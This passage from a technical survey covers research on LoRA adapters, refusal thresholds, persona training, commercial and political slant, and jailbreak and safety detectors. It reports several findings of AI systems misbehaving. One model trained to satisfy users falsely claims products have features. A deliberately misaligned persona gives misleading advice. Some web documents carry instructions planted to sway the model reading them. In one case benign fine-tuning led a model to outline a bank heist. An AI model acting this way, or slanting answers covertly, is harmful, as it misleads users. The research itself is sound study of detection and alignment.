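where T is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. Lowering T makes the model refuse more. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. At a low threshold the model declines the false premise and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. At a high one it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Changing T moves only the criterion, so the token lets an operator choose a point on the model's ROC curve. Jain and colleagues traced this curve by trying many values of T. The curve improved when they added about 1,000 examples of answerable requests that resembled ones the model should refuse, alongside some 10,000 refusals.

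Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each reason for refusing, including safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Suppressing one token mostly reduced refusals of that type and left the others alone, which is more selective than the steering that Joad and colleagues tried. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, such as questions about its feelings. The model still refused many of these after the researchers suppressed the matching token, partly because they also fitted other categories. A medical service could use separate tokens to set a low threshold for refusing dangerous requests and a higher one for refusing incomplete questions.

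## How does an adapter change what a model prioritises and emphasises?

An adapter can change a model's tone, which sources it relies on, and which values it puts first. For example, if someone asks an assistant whether to accept a job offer, one adapter might make the answer sound more enthusiastic without changing the advice. Another might make the model rely less on the recruiter's email and more on the contract. A third might make it put honesty ahead of kindness when the honest answer is discouraging. Experiments suggest that small adapters can make all three kinds of change, though some provide little evidence about side effects.

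### Tone and stress

Boggia tried to break a model's habit of correcting itself for effect, which meant changing only its wording. Each training pair matched an emphatic sentence with a plain one that meant the same, such as "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". Preference training made the habit slightly worse, while training the model to imitate plain answers almost removed it. The imitation adapter also had a rank of 32 instead of 16, so the training method was not the only difference.

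Removing the habit entirely goes too far, because people write this way too. In the Italian texts Boggia used for comparison, the construction appeared about 12 times per 10,000 words in arguments and 14 times in speeches. At three-quarters strength, the imitation adapter brought arguments close to the human rate but removed the construction completely from speeches. None of the five settings Boggia tried suited both arguments and speeches.

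A prompt achieved much of the same effect. When Boggia gave three Claude models a one-line instruction to avoid the construction, the rate fell from 56.9 to 17.2 in arguments and from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches. In another test, asking for a plainer second draft removed it completely. The adapter's main advantage is that it needs neither an extra instruction nor a second draft.

These rates come from a program that searches for "not X but Y" and similar patterns. The program missed about half of the genuine cases in a hand-labelled sample of Italian text, so the adapter's output could still contain corrections phrased in other ways even when the rate is near zero. Boggia read some of the output and found it plain and coherent, but did not measure whether the content had changed. An adapter trained to avoid the pattern may also drop corrections that carry meaning.

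### Why ranking answers correctly may not change the writing

The preference-trained adapter ranked its training pairs well and still made the model's writing worse. The quantity that direct preference optimisation (DPO) tries to minimise helps explain how this can happen:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(preferred) − change in log p(rejected)])

Here p is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, and each change is relative to the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely.

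Suppose the original model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of one in a million each. After training, the preferred answer has a probability of one in ten million and the rejected answer one in a billion. The model now favours the preferred answer by a factor of 100, but it is ten times less likely to write that answer than before. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may contain the unwanted construction just as often.

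Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the probabilities of both answers often fall after DPO, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data. The training can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites a case in which Gemma-2B refused a dangerous request before DPO but complied afterwards, because probability had moved away from refusals in general.

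Earlier work cited in the same paper links displacement to pairs whose two answers are very similar. Boggia deliberately made the two answers in each pair similar, so displacement is a plausible explanation, but Boggia did not report the probabilities that would confirm it. The adapter may also have memorised its 570 training pairs, since Boggia measured its ranking accuracy on those same pairs.

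One remedy is to reward the model for making the preferred answer more likely in absolute terms. Maiya and colleagues did this when training their persona adapters by adding a small imitation term to the DPO loss. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original.

### Which sources decide the answer

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer if the prompt argues persuasively for it. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced this error to a few attention heads, the model components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, preceded by a passage that argued for a wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion.

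In Llama-3 8B, one of the 1,024 attention heads had by far the largest effect. It copied whichever option it attended to, and the persuasive passage drew its attention to the wrong one. In cases where the passage had changed the answer, restoring the head's attention to what it had been without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 42 percentage points.

They then trained a rank-2 adapter for each of the heads they had identified. A head compares a "query" from the last token with a "key" from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. The original model calculates a key by multiplying the token's hidden state h by a matrix W. The adapter changes this to

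key = Wh + B(Aᵀh)

where A and B have two columns each. For Llama, the whole adapter contains only about 8,400 numbers. Training rewarded correct answers in the presence of a misleading passage and penalised changes to the model's answers when there was none. The table shows results on new questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly without a passage.

| Model | Accuracy with misleading passage: original | With adapter | With adapter reversed | Answers unchanged by adapter when there was no passage |
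|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.7% | 75.1% | 22.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.6% | 79.9% | 36.6% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.8% | 90.1% | 7.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4% | 75.1% | 14.8% | 95.2% |

Subtracting the adapter's update instead of adding it made every model much easier to mislead. Adapters of the same kind on randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

The adapters also worked on kinds of appeal absent from their training data. When Sun and colleagues left one of the three kinds out of training and tested on it, accuracy rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points, depending on the model and the kind of appeal. Without a passage, the models kept 89.3 to 97.9% of their original answers. The test used few questions, so these figures are imprecise. The smallest gain, for example, has a margin of error from 1.4 to 15.6 points.

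Adapters had a larger side effect in a test closer to web search. The models chose the best of four web documents for a query, one of which contained an added instruction to favour it. Adapters trained for this task reduced how often OLMo chose that document from 47% to 2%, and how often Llama did from 84% to 37%. But when none of the documents contained such an instruction, the adapted models made the same choice as the original models only 68 to 82% of the time. Some of the new choices may have been just as good, because the test had no independently correct answer.

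### Is resistance to persuasion a capability?

The original models already gave the same answers when nobody argued otherwise, so the adapters did not teach them those answers. In that sense, the adapters changed what the models attended to. But telling one kind of case from another is also a capability, and a model that learned to separate misleading arguments from sound ones would have become more capable in a useful way.

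The accuracy figures cannot show whether the adapter made the model better at telling misleading passages from sound ones, because every passage in the test argued for a wrong answer. A model that ignored all passages would score perfectly. To calculate discriminability (d'), which measures this ability, a developer would need the share of misleading passages that the model resists and the share of sound passages that it wrongly resists. If both shares rose together, the adapter would only have made the model more resistant to passages in general.

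This risk is real because the same heads also respond to good evidence. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues used pairs of contexts, an ambiguous one that left a question open and an informative one that settled it. Copying just the output of Llama's main head from the informative context into the ambiguous one made the model choose the supported answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs. An adapter that makes this head less responsive to arguments could therefore make the model worse at using new information.

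However, a probe could tell tokens in the correct option from tokens in the promoted one about 81 to 90% of the time on new questions. The adapters may have used this information to choose between the options, instead of discounting every passage. Until someone also tests the adapters with accurate passages, the fairest description is that they made the models more reliable at using knowledge they already had.

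### Which values win

Maiya and colleagues tried to change a model's character more broadly. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The constitution guided the preferred answers for DPO. A second round of training, on the model's own reflections and conversations with itself, was meant to add details the constitution had left out.

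To find out what had changed, they measured "revealed preferences" instead of asking the model to describe itself. A system prompt offered the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. About 25,000 such choices gave each of some 150 traits an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the model chooses trait a over trait b with probability

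P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

where R is a trait's rating. A lead of 200 points means that the model chooses that trait about 76% of the time.

Training raised the ratings of the traits in each constitution and lowered those of their opposites, even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour. Both the caring persona and a persona that put the flourishing of humanity first made arrogance less likely. The flourishing persona was more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter, while the caring one was gentler. The three models also became more alike. Training for the caring persona raised the average correlation between their rankings of the traits from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

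The second round of training made the personas more persistent. To test this, the researchers let the original model answer a request, then switched to the adapted model and asked it to say more. They used a classifier to try to identify the persona from the second answer. For Llama, the classifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both rounds. The scores for the other two models improved similarly.

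An AI judge also rated the adapted models as more coherent than prompted or steered ones. For Llama, the judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the prompted model's 89% of the time and to the steered model's 78% of the time. For Gemma, the advantage over prompting was only 57% to 43%, within the margin of error. The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred answers used in training, so it may have favoured a style similar to its own.

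The paper concludes that character training has little effect on capability unless the persona calls for it. The scores mostly support this. The "misaligned" persona was deliberately harmful and gave plausible but misleading advice.

| Model | TruthfulQA: original | Flourishing | Misaligned | MMLU: original | Flourishing | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
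| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 35.6 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 35.8 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 56.8 |

The misaligned persona's low scores don't prove that the models forgot anything, since its training answers were often subtly wrong on purpose. Qwen's score for common misconceptions fell by 19 points while its general knowledge score barely changed, which looks more like a change in what the model tends to say than a loss of knowledge. The flourishing persona's results are harder to explain, because Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by almost seven points even though the persona's constitution calls for telling hard truths.

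The Elo ratings measure character better than they measure priorities among values. Most of the traits describe a manner of speaking, and a model that would rather be supportive than pedantic might still put honesty first when it had to disappoint someone. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) addresses these priorities more directly. It trains one LoRA for each value in a standard psychological list and generates requests for advice in which two values conflict, such as a choice between an adventurous job abroad and staying close to family. Each request comes with two short answers, one for each value, and the procedure keeps only conflicts in which both sides are defensible.

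Steering can also change how a model resolves such conflicts. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, found directions in a model's hidden states associated with values such as helpfulness and honesty. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along combinations of these directions shifted its trade-offs as intended for all eight pairs of values they tested. An adapter could probably produce similar shifts, but they did not test one.

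### Commercial slant

A model may favour some brands before anyone adds an adapter. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which three models chose among ten products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. The original model is therefore not a neutral standard for judging an adapter, though its preference isn't necessarily wrong, since a shopper might reasonably prefer a brand with a track record.

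Training can change a model's brand preferences even if the data hardly mention brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend several and pick one. The brand named most often differed from the brand picked most often in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but picked Brooks.

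Parikh then examined three open models with published versions from each stage of training. In those 26 categories, preference training raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the best-known one by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning had little effect. Yet a search of 260,000 preference pairs used to train one of the models found only three in which the preferred answer recommended the brand in question.

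Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the AI models that judge which answers are better. One of the three open models, Tulu 3, was trained on pairs of answers rated by GPT-4o, and preference training moved its choices about eight points towards the brands GPT-4o favours. This evidence is limited because it comes from one judge, a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the pairs. In another of the models, the probabilities moved first and the brands it wrote changed only at a later stage. All three models went through full training stages, so the size of the effect in an adapter is unknown. A developer who uses another model to choose preferred answers still has reason to check brand recommendations, whatever the adapter is for.

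Labels can also introduce a preference. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) examines a version of Qwen-7B fine-tuned on 700,000 examples to judge whether an advertisement suits a search. The model rated the same advertisement higher when it carried one retailer's name than when it carried most other names. Removing half of that retailer's favourably labelled training examples reduced the advantage, while removing half of all its examples at random made no real difference. The proportion of favourable examples apparently mattered more than how often the retailer appeared.

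### Political slant

Fine-tuning on answers that are each defensible can also give a model a political slant. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. All were in dry academic prose, and none mentioned parties or politicians. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stressed that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning one stressed that income from capital goes mostly to the rich. OpenAI's moderation system accepted all the data.

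GPT-4.1 adopted the political slant of the answers it was trained on and carried it over to unrelated subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers outside economics moved by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left, depending on the slant of the training answers. Its mathematics score on GSM8K stayed within one point of the original. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA on Gemma-3 12B and found smaller shifts in the same directions, of 0.04 and 0.09. The two experiments used different models and training set-ups, so LoRA may not be the reason for the smaller shifts.

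Within economics, a prompt containing five of the training answers produced most of the same slant. An operator who wants a model to favour a particular view on one subject may therefore not need to train it.

An adapter can also change how a model responds about one person. In *Propaganda AI* (2025), a LoRA made Llama 3.1 8B's responses about a single public figure negative, with no broad change on other topics. The effect was strong when a quarter of the training examples were biased. That was the lower of the two proportions reported, so a smaller share may also be enough.

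Measuring slant requires taking the model's starting point into account. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that its four original models generally leaned left, so an adapter that moves such a model to the right might bring it closer to the centre. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so data that look neutral to their author may still change a model.

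Fine-tuning can also change a model's political test scores for reasons unrelated to politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed Gemma and Llama models' scores on a popular political questionnaire regardless of what the training data contained. A control adapter is therefore needed to show that a shift came from slanted examples.

### Why accuracy tests miss selective emphasis

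Suppose a saver asks whether a fund is a good place for money they will need in three years. Two versions of a model answer from the same report:

- "The fund has returned an average of 9% a year over the past decade, ahead of most of its competitors."
- "The fund lost 38% in its worst year and took more than three years to recover."

Both answers can be true of the same fund, and a fact-checker would accept both, but the first leaves out the risk that matters most to this saver. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to illustrate paltering, misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

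A knowledge quiz would miss the difference too, because both versions might answer correctly when asked for a particular fact, such as the fund's largest loss. In an ordinary conversation, the model also has to select which facts to mention, which a quiz doesn't test. Promotion can also depend on this selection. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that commercial content in an answer need not contain anything false. Graham and colleagues built a training set on this principle, with 50 answers promoting dietary supplements. Research supported every claim, but the answers emphasised whatever would help sell the product.

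Training can also change what a model tells users without much changing what it can recognise as true. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B as a shopping assistant before and after training it to satisfy users. When the product information showed that an item lacked the feature a user wanted, the share of answers claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers compared these claims with the probabilities the model gave in a multiple-choice format, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become much more confused about it. A multiple-choice quiz alone could therefore have missed the change, although checking the model's answers to users would have caught the false claims.

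A test of emphasis has to cover what answers leave out. A developer can list the facts that matter for each question before running the test, then count how often each version of the model mentions them and note how early they appear. If the original model mentions a fund's worst year in 80 of 100 answers and the adapted model mentions it in 30 of 100, the adapter has changed the emphasis, even if all the answers are entirely true.

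## How does an adapter change what a model flags?

An adapter can make a model flag more cases, flag fewer, or get better at choosing which ones to flag. The first two changes only move the threshold, but they can more than double or halve the work of the people who check the flags.

### A separate moderator or an adapter on the assistant

One way to add flags to an assistant is to run a separate moderation model that labels each message. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one that answers "safe" or "unsafe", with the probability of the first token serving as a confidence score. This approach works with any assistant, including one whose weights the operator can't change, but the moderator needs its own memory and has to process every conversation itself.

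The alternative is to attach a flagging adapter to the assistant. Greenewald and colleagues trained several for an IBM Granite model with eight billion weights. One marks a user's message as a possible jailbreak. Another checks whether the retrieved documents can answer the user's question, so that the assistant can reply that it doesn't know. A third rates the model's certainty in the answer it has just given, from 0 (about 5%) to 9 (about 95%). The same design suits adapters that detect claims the documents don't support.

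The certainty adapter uses Granite's hidden states, which a separate moderator doesn't have. To make its training data, the researchers trained a probe to predict from these states whether an answer was correct. They then trained the adapter to output the probe's estimate. The adapter can therefore judge only answers from the model it is attached to.

### How activated LoRA works

Ordinary LoRA can't reuse the results that a model has stored for earlier text. These are a key for each token, which later tokens match against their queries, and a value, which is the information the token passes on. Activated LoRA can reuse them because it leaves the earlier part of the conversation alone:

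1. The assistant processes the conversation with its original weights and stores the keys and values.
2. When a check is due, the software adds a short trigger to the end of the text. The trigger for the certainty check is four tokens long and includes the word "certainty".
3. The adapter switches on at the trigger. If h is a token's hidden state, W the original matrix and BA the adapter's update, then

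   key = Wh for tokens before the trigger

   key = (W + BA)h for tokens from the trigger onwards

Queries and values follow the same rule.
4. The new tokens attend to the stored keys and values, and the model writes a short verdict, such as "Y" for a jailbreak or "N" for none.
5. The adapter switches off, and the assistant continues from the stored results. If it needs to read the verdict, it reprocesses only those few tokens.

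Using stored results to run a 20-token check on a 10,000-token conversation requires hundreds of times fewer comparisons between tokens than reprocessing everything. Several adapters can share the same stored results. A check can also run before the assistant answers, and the assistant then reuses what the check computed.

The disadvantage is that activated LoRA can't change how the model processes the conversation, so it has to work with the keys and values the original model stored. Ordinary LoRA can alter these to make useful information easier to find. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that this difference is why activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank.

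### Speed and accuracy against ordinary LoRA

*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) added the method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, 84% of the lookups for stored results succeeded, compared with none for ordinary LoRA. With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the 16-token check ran up to 58 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA, not counting the time the assistant takes to answer. The advantage shrinks when long prompts arrive too quickly, because the server runs out of memory and overwrites stored results before the adapter can use them.

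The table compares accuracy on two of the Granite checks. It gives the hit rates (H) and false-alarm rates (F) that Greenewald and colleagues report, and the d' and c calculated from them.

| Check | Adapter | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Ordinary | 89.8% | 1.1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Jailbreaks | Activated | 86.3% | 1.3% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Unanswerable single questions | Ordinary | 68.0% | 12.8% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
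| Unanswerable single questions | Activated | 81.1% | 16.7% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Unanswerable questions in conversations | Ordinary | 89.3% | 17.6% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Unanswerable questions in conversations | Activated | 89.1% | 17.0% | 2.2 | −0.1 |

Neither kind of adapter is consistently better. The researchers describe the difference on jailbreaks as very small, but the activated adapter missed roughly 57 more of them. This estimate assumes that about half of the 3,282 test prompts were jailbreaks, as the accuracy figures imply. On single questions, the activated adapter flagged more readily and was slightly better at telling the two groups apart.

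In 28 further comparisons on other tasks, ordinary LoRA scored on average only 0.6 percentage points higher than the activated version. Individual results varied much more. On one Hindi writing task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% with ordinary LoRA and 35% with the activated version, so a developer should compare the two on the task they care about. These figures don't show how much either adapter improved on the original model.

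### Training a policy in or writing it down

To build a flagging system, people traditionally label thousands of examples according to a policy on what counts as a violation, then train a classifier on them. The classifier has to infer the policy from the labels alone. An adapter trained on labelled examples learns the policy in the same way.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models as an alternative. They take the policy as text alongside each message, reason about how it applies, and then give a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria, and borderline examples. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but putting several policies in one prompt makes them slightly less accurate.

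A written policy is much easier to change than a trained adapter. If a gaming forum decides to allow jokes about cheating but not links to cheating software, a moderator can edit a sentence in the policy and test it immediately. With an adapter, someone has to relabel the affected examples and retrain it.

Like a system prompt, a written policy is easier to inspect than an adapter. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released teen-safety policies as prompts, which parents or regulators can read as easily as developers can. Someone still has to test whether the model applies the policies as a reader would expect.

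OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model, and that reasoning about every message is slow. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages that may be relevant and sends only those to the reasoning model.

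A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a model to apply written policies in general. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this with small models, using a rank-128 LoRA for the first training stage and reinforcement learning for the second. They tested the trained models on policies from categories left out of training. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed violations and false flags.

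| Model | F1 on new policies | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B (fixed categories) | 73.7 | 0.83 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 88.2 | 7.45 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.55 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 62.97 |

Most of the delay comes from reasoning, so a system with a written policy doesn't have to be slow. The comparison probably favours AdaGuard, because the same automated process generated its training data and the new policies.

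Training raised F1, scored separately for each policy, from 74.8 to 80.1 for the Gemma model behind AdaGuard and from 26.8 to 64.5 for an Nvidia model. F1 depends on the threshold, and the training also rewarded answers in the right format, so we can't tell from these gains how much better the models became at recognising violations.

### What reviewers have to read

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and reviewers read every message the model flags. The table shows the results for two levels of discriminability and several thresholds.

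| Model and threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 841 | 159 | about 15,700 | 5% |
| d' = 2, c = 0.5 | 691 | 309 | about 6,600 | 9% |
| d' = 3, c = 0 | 933 | 67 | about 6,600 | 12% |
| d' = 2, F = 1% | 372 | 628 | 990 | 27% |
| d' = 3, F = 1% | 750 | 250 | 990 | 43% |

An adapter that raises c from 0 to 0.5 spares reviewers about 9,100 false flags but makes the model miss 150 more harmful messages. At half a minute per flag, review time falls from 138 hours to 61. That may be a good trade if the harmful messages are spam, but probably not if they are threats of violence. Reviewers would notice that a larger share of the flags were correct, although the model had become no better at recognising harm.

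The share of correct flags also depends on how common harmful messages are. In the test of the activated jailbreak adapter, where about half the prompts were jailbreaks, more than 98% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of prompts were jailbreaks and its error rates stayed the same, 40% of its flags would be correct.

### Detection at low false-alarm rates

Harmless messages usually outnumber harmful ones, so operators often want a detector that flags no more than 1% of the harmless ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Maryland, tested how well detectors work under that limit. Some detectors looked for unsafe text and others for hallucinations, meaning answers that the source documents don't support. The researchers measured accuracy at the default threshold, and recall (the share of bad texts a detector finds) with the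 threshold high enough to flag at most 1% of good texts.

The table compares Llama-3 8B before and after fine-tuning as a detector. Each version either wrote out its reasoning before the verdict or gave the verdict directly.

| Task and mode | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Recall at 1% false alarms: before | Recall at 1% false alarms: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text, with reasoning | 77.7% | 80.6% | 29.5% | 13.8% |
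| Unsafe text, direct | 80.0% | 76.9% | 31.8% | 40.0% |
| Hallucinations, with reasoning | 73.1% | 83.0% | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| Hallucinations, direct | 67.2% | 71.9% | 29.0% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning improved both measures for hallucinations, but for unsafe text it raised accuracy and lowered recall at 1% false alarms. A developer who chose a safety detector by accuracy would pick the fine-tuned version with reasoning, which has by far the lowest recall. On the platform in the example above, it would find about 138 of the 1,000 harmful messages, while the fine-tuned version without reasoning would find about 400.

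Reasoning lowers recall because it makes the detector assign too much probability to its wrong answers. In one example, a user asked for a one-minute video script about making money with AI tools. The detector initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but 99% after reasoning. Raising the threshold enough to remove a false flag like this would also remove most of the correct flags.

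How a detector reports its confidence also affects how much unsafe text it catches at a given false alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its reasoning turned off. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 10.0% of unsafe text when asked to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and 30.6% when they used the probability of the verdict token instead. Stated confidence tends to fall on a few values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. An operator whose adapter answers only "Y" or "N" can set the threshold more finely by using the probability of "Y".

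A claim that a tuned detector is "better" therefore needs to include the false-alarm rate at which it is better. A higher AUC isn't enough, because AUC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate, including many that no operator would accept.

There is less direct evidence on adapters, because Chegini and colleagues studied fine-tuning without examining adapters separately. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports AUC for a two-stage safety detector with and without the LoRA adapters that form its second stage. The adapters raised AUC by 0.046 to 0.096 on four models but lowered it on two others, including from 0.919 to 0.818 on GPT-OSS 20B. Training an adapter to flag can therefore make a detector worse at telling cases apart. However, the comparison starts from a detector that had already completed one stage of training, and AUC doesn't measure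 performance at a 1% false-alarm rate specifically.

### When the model underneath changes

A threshold that works for one version of a model may not work for the next. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts from a model's hidden states and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the platform above, the worst case would mean about 15,000 false flags instead of 1,000.

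The opposite can also happen. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed both problems. Recalculating the threshold from stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1% in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, and it required no new labels.

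These results concern probes, but a flagging adapter also depends on the model's hidden states, so its threshold needs the same check whenever the model changes. Adding an ordinary adapter to the assistant for another purpose also changes the hidden states, and could make a reliable probe less reliable. Activated LoRA carries less of this risk because it leaves all hidden states before the trigger unchanged.

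## What else changes when an adapter is trained for one purpose?

An adapter can change behaviour that its training data don't cover. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they added an adapter trained on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the model's answer began "1. Plan the heist". The model still refused when they instead used an adapter trained on 1,600 GSM8K maths problems.

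### How often harmless data weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. They trained each combination of model and dataset three times, with different random seeds. Of the 138 resulting versions, 120 used rank-16 LoRA adapters and 18 were full fine-tunes of two of the models. Each version responded to 288 harmful requests, and a separate language model judged whether it had complied.

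Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Nearly all of these had been trained on instruction-style data, either Alpaca, a similar collection called Dolly, or programming requests from Code-Alpaca. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. Medical exam questions never weakened refusals, and the maths problems in GSM8K did so in only one model, OLMo 2 13B, where harmful compliance rose from 1% to between 24% and 36%. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a narrow set of maths problems will leave refusals unchanged.

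Harmful compliance rates also varied by chance. Versions that differed only in their random seed had rates a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. Retraining an adapter, even on the same data, is therefore a reason to test it again.

A ninth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, almost stopped writing out its reasoning before answering after it was trained on instruction-style data. It originally completed its reasoning for 249 of the 288 harmful requests, but after training, at most 50 of 676 test answers contained a completed block of reasoning. The training answers had none, so the adapter had apparently learned to skip it. Cao and colleagues left this model out of their main results because they could no longer compare its behaviour before and after training on the same kind of text.

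### Where the change appears inside the model

Training might make a model refuse fewer harmful requests by erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests from its hidden states, or by reducing the effect of that difference on the answer. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. Training a new probe for each version would have shown only that the information was still there in some form, while reusing the original probe also tests whether it is still in the same form.

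They read the hidden states at two positions. The first is the last token of the user's request. Chat software then adds a few marker tokens to show that it is the assistant's turn, and the second position is the last of these, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each position they calculated

retention = d' of the probe in the fine-tuned version / d' of the probe in the original model

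A retention of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before. The table gives medians.

| Probe and position | Refusals held | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, frozen probe, end of request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harm, frozen probe, just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Harm, new probe, just before the answer | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Length of request, frozen probe, just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

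At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, versions with weaker refusals had typically lost more than half of the separation. With the threshold set for the original model, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that point, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

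Some loss at the second position is normal, because training on any answers changes the state the model starts writing from. The length probe, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation there. But the harm probe's results tracked refusals much more closely than the length probe's did. Within each of the eight models, the harm probe retained less of its separation in every version with weakened refusals than in any version whose refusals held. New probes did better, which shows that part of the loss came from a change in how the model represents harm.

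The requests a model answered had also moved furthest. Llama's Alpaca version complied when asked for tools to scrape email addresses. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, this request's score fell from 0.65 to 0.01 when measured just before the answer, but changed little, from 0.84 to 0.90, when measured at the end of the request.

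This differs from a change of threshold, because harmful requests moved towards harmless ones while the harmless ones stayed where they were. But the two groups overlapped very little even just before the answer (AUC was at least 0.981), so a new threshold could have separated them. These figures describe the probe. The models' own d' and c can't be calculated, because only answers to harmful requests were judged and there is therefore no false-alarm rate.

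Harm is "decodable" if a probe can detect it from the model's hidden states. This doesn't prove that the same information affects whether the model refuses. Laubrock's original model, for example, contained information about who wrote a text, but that information hardly affected its answers. The study also doesn't show that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals, since something else that training altered could cause both.

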